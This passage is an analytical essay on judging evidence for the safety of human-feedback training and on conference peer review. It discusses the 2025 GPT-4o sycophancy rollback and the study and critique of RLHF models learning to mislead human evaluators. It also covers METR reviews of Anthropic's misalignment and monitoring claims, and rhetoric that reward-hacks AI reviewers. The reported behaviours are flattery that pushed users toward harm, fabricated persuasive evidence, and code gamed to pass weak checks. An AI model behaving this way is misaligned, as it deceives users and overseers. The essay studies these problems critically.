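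When authors know where a harm is likely, testing there takes fewer trials than testing random prompts. Suppose one conversation in 200 involves someone in a mental health crisis. A random sample of 3,000 conversations would include about 15 of these, and even if the model handled all 15 safely, its failure rate in such conversations could be as high as 18%. If the authors instead test 300 crisis conversations and find no failures, the rate is at most about 1%, which means these failures occur in at most about 0.005% of all conversations. Establishing that with random prompts would take about 60,000 trials. However, targeted tests cover only the harms somebody has thought of.

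The formula also assumes that the checkers catch every failure. If they catch only a share $s$ of failures, the upper limit rises to $3/(ns)$. Checkers who miss half of the failures would need 6,000 trials with no detected failures to rule out a failure rate above 0.1%. Since raters often overlook factual errors in confident answers, authors need to measure $s$, for example by mixing known failures in with the other answers.

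### The GPT-4o update that users liked

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it more sycophantic, or too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the model flattered users but also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI acknowledged that this could raise safety concerns, including about mental health and emotional over-reliance.

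The update combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The ratings probably made the sycophancy worse, because users sometimes favor answers that agree with them.

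OpenAI's standard tests had generally looked good before the release. OpenAI had also run an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users to compare their reactions with those of other users, and they seemed to like it. Such a test tracks thumbs-up ratings, how much people use the model, and which of two side-by-side answers they prefer. The last measure is a win rate, with the product's own users as judges.

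Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for a while. The company had to decide whether to act on users' approval or a few testers' unease, and it released the update. By Sunday, April 27, it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The restoration took about 24 hours.

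Replacing paid raters with real users therefore doesn't solve the problem, and in this case may have made it worse. A paid rater has less reason to enjoy praise for a business plan than the person who wrote it. A short test can also miss harms that build up slowly. Weeks of flattering answers could push someone into a bad decision, even if a single one is harmless. In its first statement about the episode, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time (quoted in Willison, 2025).

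OpenAI's account doesn't include a win rate, the number of users in the A/B test or an estimate of how often the model gave harmful answers, and outsiders can't check its explanation of the cause. But its admission that it put good A/B results ahead of its testers' doubts is easy to believe, because OpenAI had little to gain from revealing this. The company promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let problems with a model's behavior block a launch even when A/B results look good.

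### A careful study of misleading answers

The GPT-4o episode suggests that training on approval can produce a model that people like more than they should. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) used a human study to test a related worry, that RLHF makes models better at convincing people that wrong answers are right.

The researchers needed tasks with known answers so that they could compare what people believed with what was true. One was QuALITY, a set of questions about passages that average around 5,000 tokens. The model had to pick one of two answers and argue for it. The other was APPS, a set of programming problems. Each problem had 34 tests on average, and a program counted as correct only if it passed all of them.

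Wen and colleagues trained models with 7 billion parameters using PPO, the same reinforcement learning algorithm as in the DPO paper's RLHF baseline. For QuALITY, they tried two reward models, a task-specific one fitted to people's judgments of answers and arguments about the passages, and a general one fitted to votes from Chatbot Arena. For APPS, they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests, to imitate human checkers, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot.

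The authors hired 45 people through the freelancing site Upwork to judge the QuALITY answers, and 20 people, mainly students of computer science or electronic engineering, to judge the programs. Everyone practiced on ten examples. The authors then dropped people who were careless, cheated or agreed with the model too readily, which left 35 readers and 10 programmers. These evaluators judged answers to 250 questions per task, from the models before and after RLHF, without knowing which model had written each answer. Readers had the passage and three minutes per answer, while programmers had ten minutes and could run the code on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

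| | QuALITY, task-specific reward | QuALITY, general reward | APPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in the share of answers people approved | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Wrong judgments, before and after RLHF | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False positives, before and after RLHF | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that people accepted as right. According to the paper's abstract, it rose by "24.1%" on QuALITY and "18.3%" on APPS, but these are percentage points. In relative terms, the rate rose by about 60%. The models' true accuracy barely improved.

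These false positive rates cover only questions that both models got wrong, roughly 100 per comparison. If each answer got one judgment, the margin of error on the difference would be about 13 points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Wen and colleagues also compared each evaluator's error rate before and after RLHF, to check that a few gullible people weren't driving the result. The error rate rose for 71% of readers with the task-specific reward, 76% with the general reward, and 90% of programmers. The programming result was barely significant (p = 0.049) because it rested on ten people.

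Readers used their full three minutes for both models, and programmers spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF (558 seconds, against 540), so lack of effort doesn't explain the errors. The evaluators' comments and tests suggest that after RLHF, the QuALITY model made up more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for its wrong answers. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and often passed the evaluators' own tests while failing the official ones.

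The authors also ran a control that rewarded models for being correct instead of for seeming correct. Accuracy rose, and people's false positive rate rose much less than before. They took this as evidence that their training code worked and that the flawed rewards had caused the larger increase.

This is a much better human study than most. The evaluators were trained strangers with a reason to be accurate, and the analysis allowed for differences between them. According to a footnote, Wen and colleagues first focused on a different set of questions and later reweighted the results. A reviewer might reasonably ask about this, but the false positive rates aren't among the figures they list as reweighted. The study also wasn't a rushed addition, since they had posted it as a preprint with the same numbers in September 2024, before ICLR released its reviews on November 12. ICLR published the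 paper in 2025.

### What the code showed

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll read the paper's code and challenged its result in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, which ICLR lists among its 2026 posters. They had planned to build on the work and began by rerunning the QuALITY experiment with the general reward model. As in the original, the reward rose during training while accuracy slipped. But their trained models gave the same letter about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others. The starting model released with the original paper already chose B for 88.5% of questions.

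They found a likely reason in the code, which kept only the first 482 tokens of each story, about a tenth of the average passage. GPT-4o judged that 88.6% of the shortened training examples no longer contained enough information to answer the questions. This is an LLM's opinion, but the estimate is probably close, because GPT-4o got over 90% of the questions right when it had the full story.

The reward models scored each answer using only the question, the two options and the model's argument; they were not given the story. The task-specific reward model had also been trained on examples without the story, so it could not check whether an argument matched it.

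The models therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly. If a model can work out 12% of the answers from the text and has to guess the rest, it will get about 56% right at best. Even when a model found the right answer, the reward model couldn't check it against the story. Arguing more convincingly was almost the only way to earn more reward, so it isn't surprising that the models learned to do that.

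Chandna and colleagues then fixed the problem by giving the full story to both the model and the reward model. They had to switch from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1 because Llama 2 can't process such long texts. They also had the model reason before choosing an answer and rewrote the reward model's prompt. Accuracy rose from about 49% to about 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had fallen from about 52% to about 50%.

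To separate the effects of these changes, they kept the new model and prompts but went back to the shortened stories. Accuracy stayed close to guessing, so the missing text clearly mattered a lot. But accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, so the reward hacking, as the critics defined it, disappeared even without the full text. This is hard to reconcile with their statement that the missing text entirely explains the hacking. The older model or the original prompts may have contributed to it.

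The critique leaves much of the original paper untested. The 24.1-point rise came from the task-specific reward model, which the critics didn't rerun, though they argue that it has the same flaw. They examined the programming experiment but didn't correct and rerun it. The experiment's code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. Still, the critics would be somewhat surprised if these problems explained most of the programming result.

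They also didn't repeat the human study. Their corrected model gives fewer wrong answers, but nobody knows how often people would accept the ones that remain. They still agree that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead people, and that this has already happened in real products.

### The authors' reply

In a reply published with the critique, the paper's authors defended the flaws as part of the design. They said they wanted to see what happens when supervision is imperfect, and that they never prompted, trained or directly rewarded the models to deceive anyone. They pointed out that popular reinforcement learning software often truncates text and that many companies can't afford to train on long passages as OpenAI or Anthropic might. They said they withheld the story from the task-specific reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long article.

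The argument about limited supervision is partly reasonable. At 250 words a minute, someone could read only about a fifth of a typical QuALITY passage in three minutes. But people can skim for the relevant part, and the reward model was given none of the passage. The authors cited earlier research in which human judges couldn't see the whole story either, but as the critics noted, those judges had other help, such as a tool that checked quotations or a second debater arguing the opposite.

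Their defense of truncation is weaker. Some companies surely shorten texts to save money, but a company that cut so much that its model had to guess on almost nine questions in ten would probably notice that the model couldn't do the task.

The bigger problem is that readers didn't know about any of this. The paper describes its method as a "standard RLHF pipeline" and contrasts it with experiments that deliberately provoke deception. Most readers would assume that a model answering questions about a story could read the story. The closest thing to a warning is an appendix table that lists the inputs to each training stage and doesn't mention the passage. But the table also leaves out the passage for the model being trained, which did get the first 482 tokens, so a careful reviewer could easily have taken the omission for shorthand.

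The human study is still good evidence that these particular models misled people, but poor evidence that ordinary RLHF does so, at least for reading comprehension. The programming result is less affected because most of the problem descriptions were complete, but it depends on ten evaluators.

### Checks that would have caught the problem

A better human study wouldn't have helped. The evaluators saw only the finished answers, so they could judge whether an answer was right but couldn't tell what the model had been able to read during training. Other checks would have been much cheaper and more useful.

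| Check | Would it have exposed the missing text? |
|---|---|
| More evaluators or more questions | No. The same effect would have had a smaller margin of error. |
| Stricter blinding, better pay or longer training for evaluators | No |
| Comparing the model's accuracy with guessing | Probably. Getting 52% on questions with two options is barely better than a coin toss. |
| Counting how often the model chose A and B | Probably. Choosing B 88.5% of the time suggests that the model wasn't using the story. |
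| Reporting how many inputs the code cut short | Yes |
| Printing a few complete inputs, exactly as the model and reward model received them | Yes |
| Having other researchers rerun the code | Yes, eventually |

The control with a perfect reward should also have been a good check, but accuracy rose, which seemed to confirm that everything worked. A model can gain a few points without the full story, either from clues in the question or from the few stories where the opening is enough to answer it. The authors needed to ask how much accuracy should have risen if the model could read the passages, as well as whether it rose.

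No one could reasonably have expected ICLR's reviewers to read all the code. But one of them could have asked how much text the model and the reward model could take in, and how many examples exceeded those limits. The authors could have counted the examples and answered within a day.

### Reviewers with inside access

Companies' safety claims often depend on evidence that outsiders can't see, so some companies let selected reviewers look at it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes a section on misalignment, the possibility that a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. The section describes the threat and makes eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. It also lists ways the argument could be wrong. For example, models may recognize tests more often than Anthropic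 believes.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates risks from advanced AI. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk being low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They had much less confidence in Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

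A conference score can't easily show that reviewers, as here, accept the conclusion but reject much of the argument for it. The distinction matters for safety because the conclusion stops being reassuring once the models become more capable.

Jurkovic and colleagues had less inside access than this may suggest. They describe their review as relatively lightweight and based it solely on Anthropic's internal report. They were engaged before Anthropic announced much broader access for outside evaluators. If a bug like the missing stories had affected one of Anthropic's experiments and the report hadn't mentioned it, they would probably have missed it for the same reason ICLR's reviewers did. Anthropic could also have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, which authors can't do to their conference reviews. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers didn't change any of their conclusions.

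METR got more access for its second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. Anthropic shared a private version of the report and extensive other data. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

The disadvantage is that the public has to take more on trust. In a companion report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR was free to say that evidence had been redacted. But outsiders can't check that evidence as Chandna and colleagues checked the paper on misleading answers, which they could do only because its authors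 had published their code.

METR records changed opinions better than OpenReview, where a new score replaces the old one. For an earlier Anthropic report, from February 2026, METR (2026) published both its original review and an updated one, with an appendix on how they differ. Anthropic was expected to revise its report in the meantime, much as authors revise a paper after a rebuttal. The updated review, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, still concludes that the report doesn't adequately support its claim of very low risk.

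Inside access also can't make up for a lack of good methods. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) points out that there is no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. Cotra worries that people are planning to audit safety claims before anyone has worked out what counts as good evidence, and argues that safety standards can't develop if everyone has to rely on judgments they can't inspect. Transparency is easier in research on human-feedback methods, because researchers can usually publish their evidence.

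### A minimum standard

The cases above suggest a standard that a paper should meet before anyone relies on it for safety. Meeting it wouldn't prove that a method is safe, but a paper that falls short hasn't ruled out a failure that has already happened or that simple arithmetic shows is possible.

| What the paper needs | Why | Can a rebuttal supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| A named harm, the intended users, and the highest acceptable failure rate | "Better captures human preferences" specifies none of these. | Yes, in a few sentences |
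| Enough trials to rule out that rate, with extra trials where the harm is likeliest | 300 clean trials still allow a rate of 1%. | Yes, if a program can check the answers, but rarely if experts have to |
| A measure of harm that doesn't depend on approval | Users liked the sycophantic GPT-4o. | Sometimes, if right answers already exist |
| Complete sample inputs, the share cut short, a comparison with guessing, and the code | A good human study can't reveal a training bug. | Yes, often within a day |
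| The same result from a second model or, better, from another team | The QuALITY result reversed when others changed the setup. | A second model perhaps, another team almost never |
| Evidence from long-term use, if the claim is about a product | Short tests can miss harms that build up. | No |

The acceptable failure rate depends on the use. A 1% rate may be fine for clumsy summaries but would be terrible for wrong drug doses. Authors should choose the acceptable rate before they see the results, or they will be tempted to choose whatever rate their sample can rule out.

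How long the trials take depends mostly on who checks the answers. If a program can check them, as with code or questions that have known answers, 3,000 trials may take only a night. People are slower and miss errors. After RLHF with the task-specific reward, the readers in the QuALITY study caught only about 35% of the wrong answers. At that detection rate, ruling out a failure rate of 0.1% would take about 8,600 judgments that find no failure, or 430 hours at three minutes each. It would usually be better to give a few experts more time, or to concentrate on the prompts where harm is most likely.

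Authors may be able to train a second model if they have the hardware ready. Each of Chandna and colleagues' corrected runs took about three days on eight high-end processors, which would fit within ICLR's discussion period. However, they often had to wait several days for the machines, and finding the problem took far longer. Authors can't arrange for independent researchers to do the same in two weeks.

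Reviewers should therefore ask for different things at different times. During a rebuttal, they can ask for sample inputs, truncation counts and a failure count on an existing test set. If the claim still depends on a measure of harm that the authors don't have, or on what happens to people after months of use, the authors should narrow the claim instead of hurrying to add another preference study. The QuALITY result, for instance, could have read like this:

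> We trained a model to argue for answers to questions about stories. It saw only the first 482 tokens of each story, and the reward model saw none of it. We then looked at the questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. People who had the full story and three minutes to check accepted 41% of its answers to these questions before training and 65% after.

Writing this would have taken a few minutes and required no new experiments. It would also have given other developers a reason to check how much their own reward models can detect.

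## Ways to raise the standard

A late human study is hard to trust partly because authors design it after reading the objections and reviewers decide what it is worth after seeing the result. Several proposals would move these decisions earlier, but few have been properly tested. *Field Experiments in the Science of Science* (Boudreau, 2026) describes causal research on peer review in general as limited.

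### Authors: plan the study and report every one

Before submitting, authors can post a dated plan for their human study on a public registry. Registries such as the Open Science Framework can hide the authors' names, so this needn't break anonymity. If a reviewer then asks for the study, the authors can start at once, and the reviewer can see from the date that the authors chose the analysis before reading the reviews.

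Authors should also report every human study they ran, because the other results can change how a favorable one should be read. Suppose a team runs three studies of the same two models, with 200 independent comparisons each, and its method wins 58%, 51% and 47%. The first study alone has a 95% confidence interval of 51% to 65%, which suggests a real lead. The three studies combined give a win rate of 52%, with an interval of 48% to 56%, which includes 50%.

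Honest authors are at a disadvantage, because a team that reports all three of its studies looks weaker than a rival that reports only its best one. Conferences could reduce this disadvantage by asking everyone, on the submission form, how many human comparisons they ran and how many the paper leaves out. Study plans can also go out of date when a better baseline appears, so authors should be free to change them as long as they date and explain the change.

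### Reviewers: say what would change the score

In *Alternative Reviewing Rubric for Machine Learning Conferences*, Schaeffer (2025) proposes a kind of contract between reviewers and authors. For each part of a paper, such as its claims or methodology, the reviewer would state how good it is now, exactly what would improve it, and how much the score would rise if the authors made that improvement well. The authors could then do the work or challenge the request.

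For a paper on human feedback, a commitment might read like this:

> My score is 3. The only evidence that people prefer this method to DPO comes from an LLM judge. I will raise my score to 4 if the authors report a blind comparison on random prompts, in which 780 people each give one judgment, and change the abstract to match the result, whichever method wins.

The last few words matter most, because if the reviewer promised a higher score only for a win, the authors would have a reason to hide a loss.

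Schaeffer's evidence comes from his own experience and a labmate's. Only 3% of his scores changed during or after the ICML 2025 rebuttals, and the labmate, who was serving as an area chair, saw two or three changes in 48 reviews. This made the rebuttal seem like wasted work. His experience may not be typical, since reviewers raised 23% of scores at ICLR 2025. ICML has since adopted part of the idea by asking reviewers for questions whose answers would change their evaluation, but it doesn't ask them to promise a particular score.

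Schaeffer would enforce the contract by changing the review form on OpenReview. The change is easy to make, but if it added ten minutes to each of the 125,048 reviews that ICLR 2027 had received by early November, reviewers would spend about ten more working years in total. Asking for a commitment only on the paper's main claim would take less time.

Reviewers and authors may also disagree about whether a study was done well, and a reviewer who later spots a serious flaw shouldn't be bound by the promise. A bigger problem is that conferences have limited room, so if most authors earn their promised points, the score needed for acceptance will rise too. Schaeffer replies that selectivity shouldn't be the field's priority, but that doesn't help a conference decide which papers to leave out. A conference could test whether commitments work by giving the new form to a random half of its papers,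 then comparing the human studies that authors add between the two halves.

### Do demanding reviews lead to better papers?

Some evidence links tough reviews to influential papers. *Demanding peer review is associated with higher impact in published science* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied 8,000 papers that Nature Communications published from 2017 to 2024. It used a language model to split the review correspondence into individual criticisms and replies, then scored each criticism for severity and quality, and each reply for how much work the authors did or promised.

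Papers with harsher criticism, better comments and more revision work tended to get more citations within three years. The pattern held after the researchers controlled for publication year, team size, the authors' career age, and the number of reviewers and rounds. Revision work had the strongest association with citations, while how constructive the comments were made little difference.

This doesn't show that demanding reviews improve papers. Ambitious papers may simply attract both more criticism and more citations. Selection could also produce the pattern, because the study includes only papers that the journal published. Suppose the journal receives 100 strong papers and 100 weak ones, and half of each group gets a demanding review. All the strong papers get in. Among the weak ones, 60% survive an easy review but only 10% survive a demanding one:

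| | Strong papers published | Weak papers published | Share that are strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy review | 50 | 30 | 63% |
| Demanding review | 50 | 5 | 91% |

Published papers that had demanding reviews would probably get more citations on average even if the reviews hadn't improved any paper. Jiang and colleagues say that their data can't show whether stricter review causes higher impact.

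The finding also gives little support to requests for human studies in particular. The link between severe criticism and citations was strongest for comments on novelty, concepts and interpretation, and comments on methodology showed no similarly strong link. Citations also measure influence, and an influential paper can be wrong. Most of these papers went through two or three rounds of review, which gave more chances to revise than a conference rebuttal does.

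### Chairs: accept the paper on condition that the study is done

If an otherwise good paper lacks a human study, the area chair could accept it on condition that the authors complete one before publication. The chair would specify the comparison, the minimum number of raters and the analysis. The authors would have, say, a month instead of five days, which would give them time for a pilot and perhaps for ethics approval.

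Acceptance should depend on the authors finishing the study and reporting it accurately. If it depended on people preferring the method, the pressure to get a good result would be even greater than in a rebuttal. Under the first condition, the conference would sometimes publish a method that people turn out not to prefer, but the authors would have to report that in the paper.

Conferences on computer systems often do something similar by assigning an accepted paper a "shepherd", a reviewer who checks that the authors make the agreed changes. This adds work, and *Will anyone review this paper?* (2025) gives NeurIPS as an example of a conference that keeps its reviewing load down by not allowing revision and re-review. But few papers would need such checks. If ICLR had imposed such a condition on one in twenty of the papers it accepted in 2026, and each took two hours to check, the total would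 have been about 540 hours. Chairs would also have to be willing to withdraw an acceptance, or authors would soon ignore the condition.

Registered reports move the decision earlier still, to before there are any results. Reviewers judge the question and the plan, and the journal or conference promises to publish the outcome if the researchers follow the plan. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared registered reports in psychology with ordinary papers and found that the first hypothesis was supported in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers. Some of the gap may arise because researchers choose the format for riskier questions, but the gap is too large to dismiss.

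A workshop at NeurIPS 2020 tried this on a small scale, reviewing proposals first and inviting authors to report their results later. The format would suit a large comparison of existing methods, such as DPO against RLHF, where the models are ready and the main question is what people prefer. It doesn't suit work on a new method, which usually takes a lot of trial and error. Waiting for two rounds of review is also a drawback in a fast-moving field.

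### Checking code and publishing critiques

Human studies can't reveal a training bug, so chairs also need someone to look at the code. NeurIPS began to expect code with accepted papers in 2019. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre et al., 2020) reports that nearly 75% of accepted papers then came with code, up from under 50% the year before. Having the code makes checks possible but doesn't ensure that anyone runs it.

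Repeating the training would be too expensive for most papers. A technical reviewer could instead print a few complete inputs, which would have exposed the missing stories in the study of misleading answers. Conferences could arrange this check for every safety-relevant claim and a random sample of other papers. Some companies won't release their code, so strictly requiring it could keep out useful research. Those companies could at least supply complete sample inputs.

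Some problems will emerge only after publication. Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2025 that machine-learning conferences should open a "Refutations and Critiques" track for papers that challenge earlier ones. Critiques can be accepted without such a track, as Chandna and colleagues' challenge was when ICLR took it as an ordinary poster. But reviewers who look for novelty may undervalue a paper whose main result is that an earlier finding doesn't hold up. With a separate track, conferences could tell reviewers to judge whether the critique is correct and important.

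Such a track would need expert reviewers, because checking a dispute can mean reading two papers and two sets of code. It could also reward people for exaggerating small mistakes. Publishing the original authors' reply beside the critique would help, as it did for the study of misleading answers.

### A cheaper way to choose papers

All these checks take time that reviewers don't have. Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei (2026), in *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit*, propose saving time by giving full reviews only to the most promising papers. For every 1,000 submissions, their staged design works like this:

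1. An AI system checks each paper for clarity and basic errors, and turns back 200.
2. The AI drafts a short summary of each remaining paper, called a gist, which covers the problem, the idea, the claimed result and the evidence. The authors correct it.
3. Each submission supplies one of its authors as a reader. These readers sort random sets of ten gists from best to worst, until twenty people have ranked each paper.
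4. The top 300 papers get three full reviews each. The reviewers check whether each paper delivers what its gist claims, and the conference accepts 245 based on the gist rankings and the reviews together.

Sorting takes 1,600 hours and the full reviews take 1,800. Together, that is 3.4 hours per submission, or 57% of the six hours needed to give every paper three full reviews. Adding the half hour that authors spend correcting each gist would bring the total to nearly two thirds.

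The staged design has been tested only in simulations, where it chose papers better than the current process. In the first simulation, it accepted 95.5% of the papers ranked between the top 3% and top 10%, compared with 74% under the current process. Arbuzov and colleagues later repeated the simulation with reviews as noisy as those at ICLR 2027. The staged design accepted 76% of the best quarter of papers, compared with 57% for three full reviews scored on a continuous scale and 53% with ICLR's four score levels and actual number of reviews.

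These results assume that someone sorting ten gists in an hour judges each paper about as well as a reviewer who reads it in full. Nobody has measured this for conference papers. The nearest precedent is at the ALMA observatory, where astronomers rank one another's short proposals in sets of ten, with results broadly similar to those of expert panels. In the simulation, the design still accepted 85.8% of the papers in that 3–10% group even when gist rankings were three times as noisy as a full review.

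Gists could be a particularly bad fit for claims about human preferences. "People preferred our method 58% of the time" sounds the same whether 11 people or 1,100 made the comparison. Reviewers would have to catch the difference at the last stage, a check the simulation doesn't include. The simulation also measures quality by what readers' judgments have in common, so it can't show whether a study that impresses all of them is good.

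Under the staged design, authors whose papers fall short at an earlier stage would get the AI's report, and perhaps a rough rank, but no written review. They might never learn that their evidence was insufficient. But the design would free about 80,000 hours at a conference the size of NeurIPS 2026. Spending one extra hour on the human-study data and code of every accepted paper would use less than a tenth of those hours.

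### AI reviewers

The best case for using AI in reviewing comes from a randomized trial at ICLR 2025, described in *Can LLM Feedback Enhance Review Quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul et al., 2025). An AI system read more than 20,000 randomly selected reviews for vague comments, misunderstandings of the paper and unprofessional remarks, and privately suggested improvements to the reviewers. Reviewers could ignore the suggestions, but 27% of those who received feedback updated their reviews, adding 80 words on average. Researchers who didn't know which version was which found the updated reviews more informative.

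This kind of help could turn "needs human evaluation" into a request authors can act on. The AI didn't score the papers, so its mistakes mattered less. However, a more informative review doesn't necessarily lead to a better decision.

Letting AI systems score papers is riskier, because wording can sway them. For *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), researchers took 120 papers submitted to ICLR 2026 and had two language models rewrite them in opposite directions. One version might emphasize the paper's advantage over other methods, for example, while another played it down. The instructions were to keep the methods, results and meaning the same. Five AI reviewers then scored the originals and the rewrites. These are the average changes in the overall score:

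| What the rewrite changed | Stronger, broader or more formal wording | More cautious, narrower or plainer wording |
|---|---|---|
| Emphasis on favorable results | +0.29 | −0.30 |
| Claims of novelty | +0.19 | −0.35 |
| Breadth of the claims | +0.14 | −0.29 |
| Prominence of the contributions | +0.19 | +0.05 |
| Technical formality | +0.14 | +0.03 |
| Complexity of the language | +0.02 | +0.01 |

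The AI reviewers tended to give lower scores to papers that described their claims cautiously, which is the wrong incentive for a paper with a small human study. The effects varied a lot between reviewers, and emphasizing favorable results raised the average score by as much as 0.93 points in one combination of rewriter, reviewer and prompt. Telling the reviewers to be strict lowered scores by 1.36 points on average but didn't consistently make them less sensitive to wording.

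Li and colleagues used automatic checks to protect elements such as citations, equations and code, but preserving the meaning depended mainly on the instructions, so some rewrites may have changed more than the wording. Human reviewers may be swayed by wording too. Hosking and colleagues' raters missed more errors in assertive answers, and Li and colleagues didn't ask people to score the rewrites. But if a conference used the same AI reviewer for every paper, authors could test different wordings on it before submitting.

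A strict prompt can help with a different weakness, being too generous. In *SoundnessBench* (2026), the language model Llama 3.3 identified only 5.4% of the research proposals that experts considered unsound. With a harsher prompt, it identified 55.6%, but the share of sound proposals it recognized fell from 100% to 74.4%. Newer models may do better.

Newer models still have trouble judging which safety research is worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers to score research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, discuss their disagreements with a partner, and score the proposals again. It kept 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers were confident and the scores differed by at least two points out of five. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the researchers' preferred proposal 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other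 researchers. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents.

With only 92 pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the test can't reliably rank the models. The human figure is uncertain too. Agreement was 83% on the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals. Baig and colleagues found that Fable 5 reached 69% on pairs of proposals that answered different questions, and they expect future models to close the gap.

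Checking the evidence in a finished paper may be easier for a model than predicting which proposal experts will like, but TASTE doesn't test this kind of checking. An AI system could find and quote the passages that give the number of raters, the confidence interval and the order in which raters saw the answers. A reviewer can verify those quotations in a few minutes, whereas an overall score from the same system is much harder to check.
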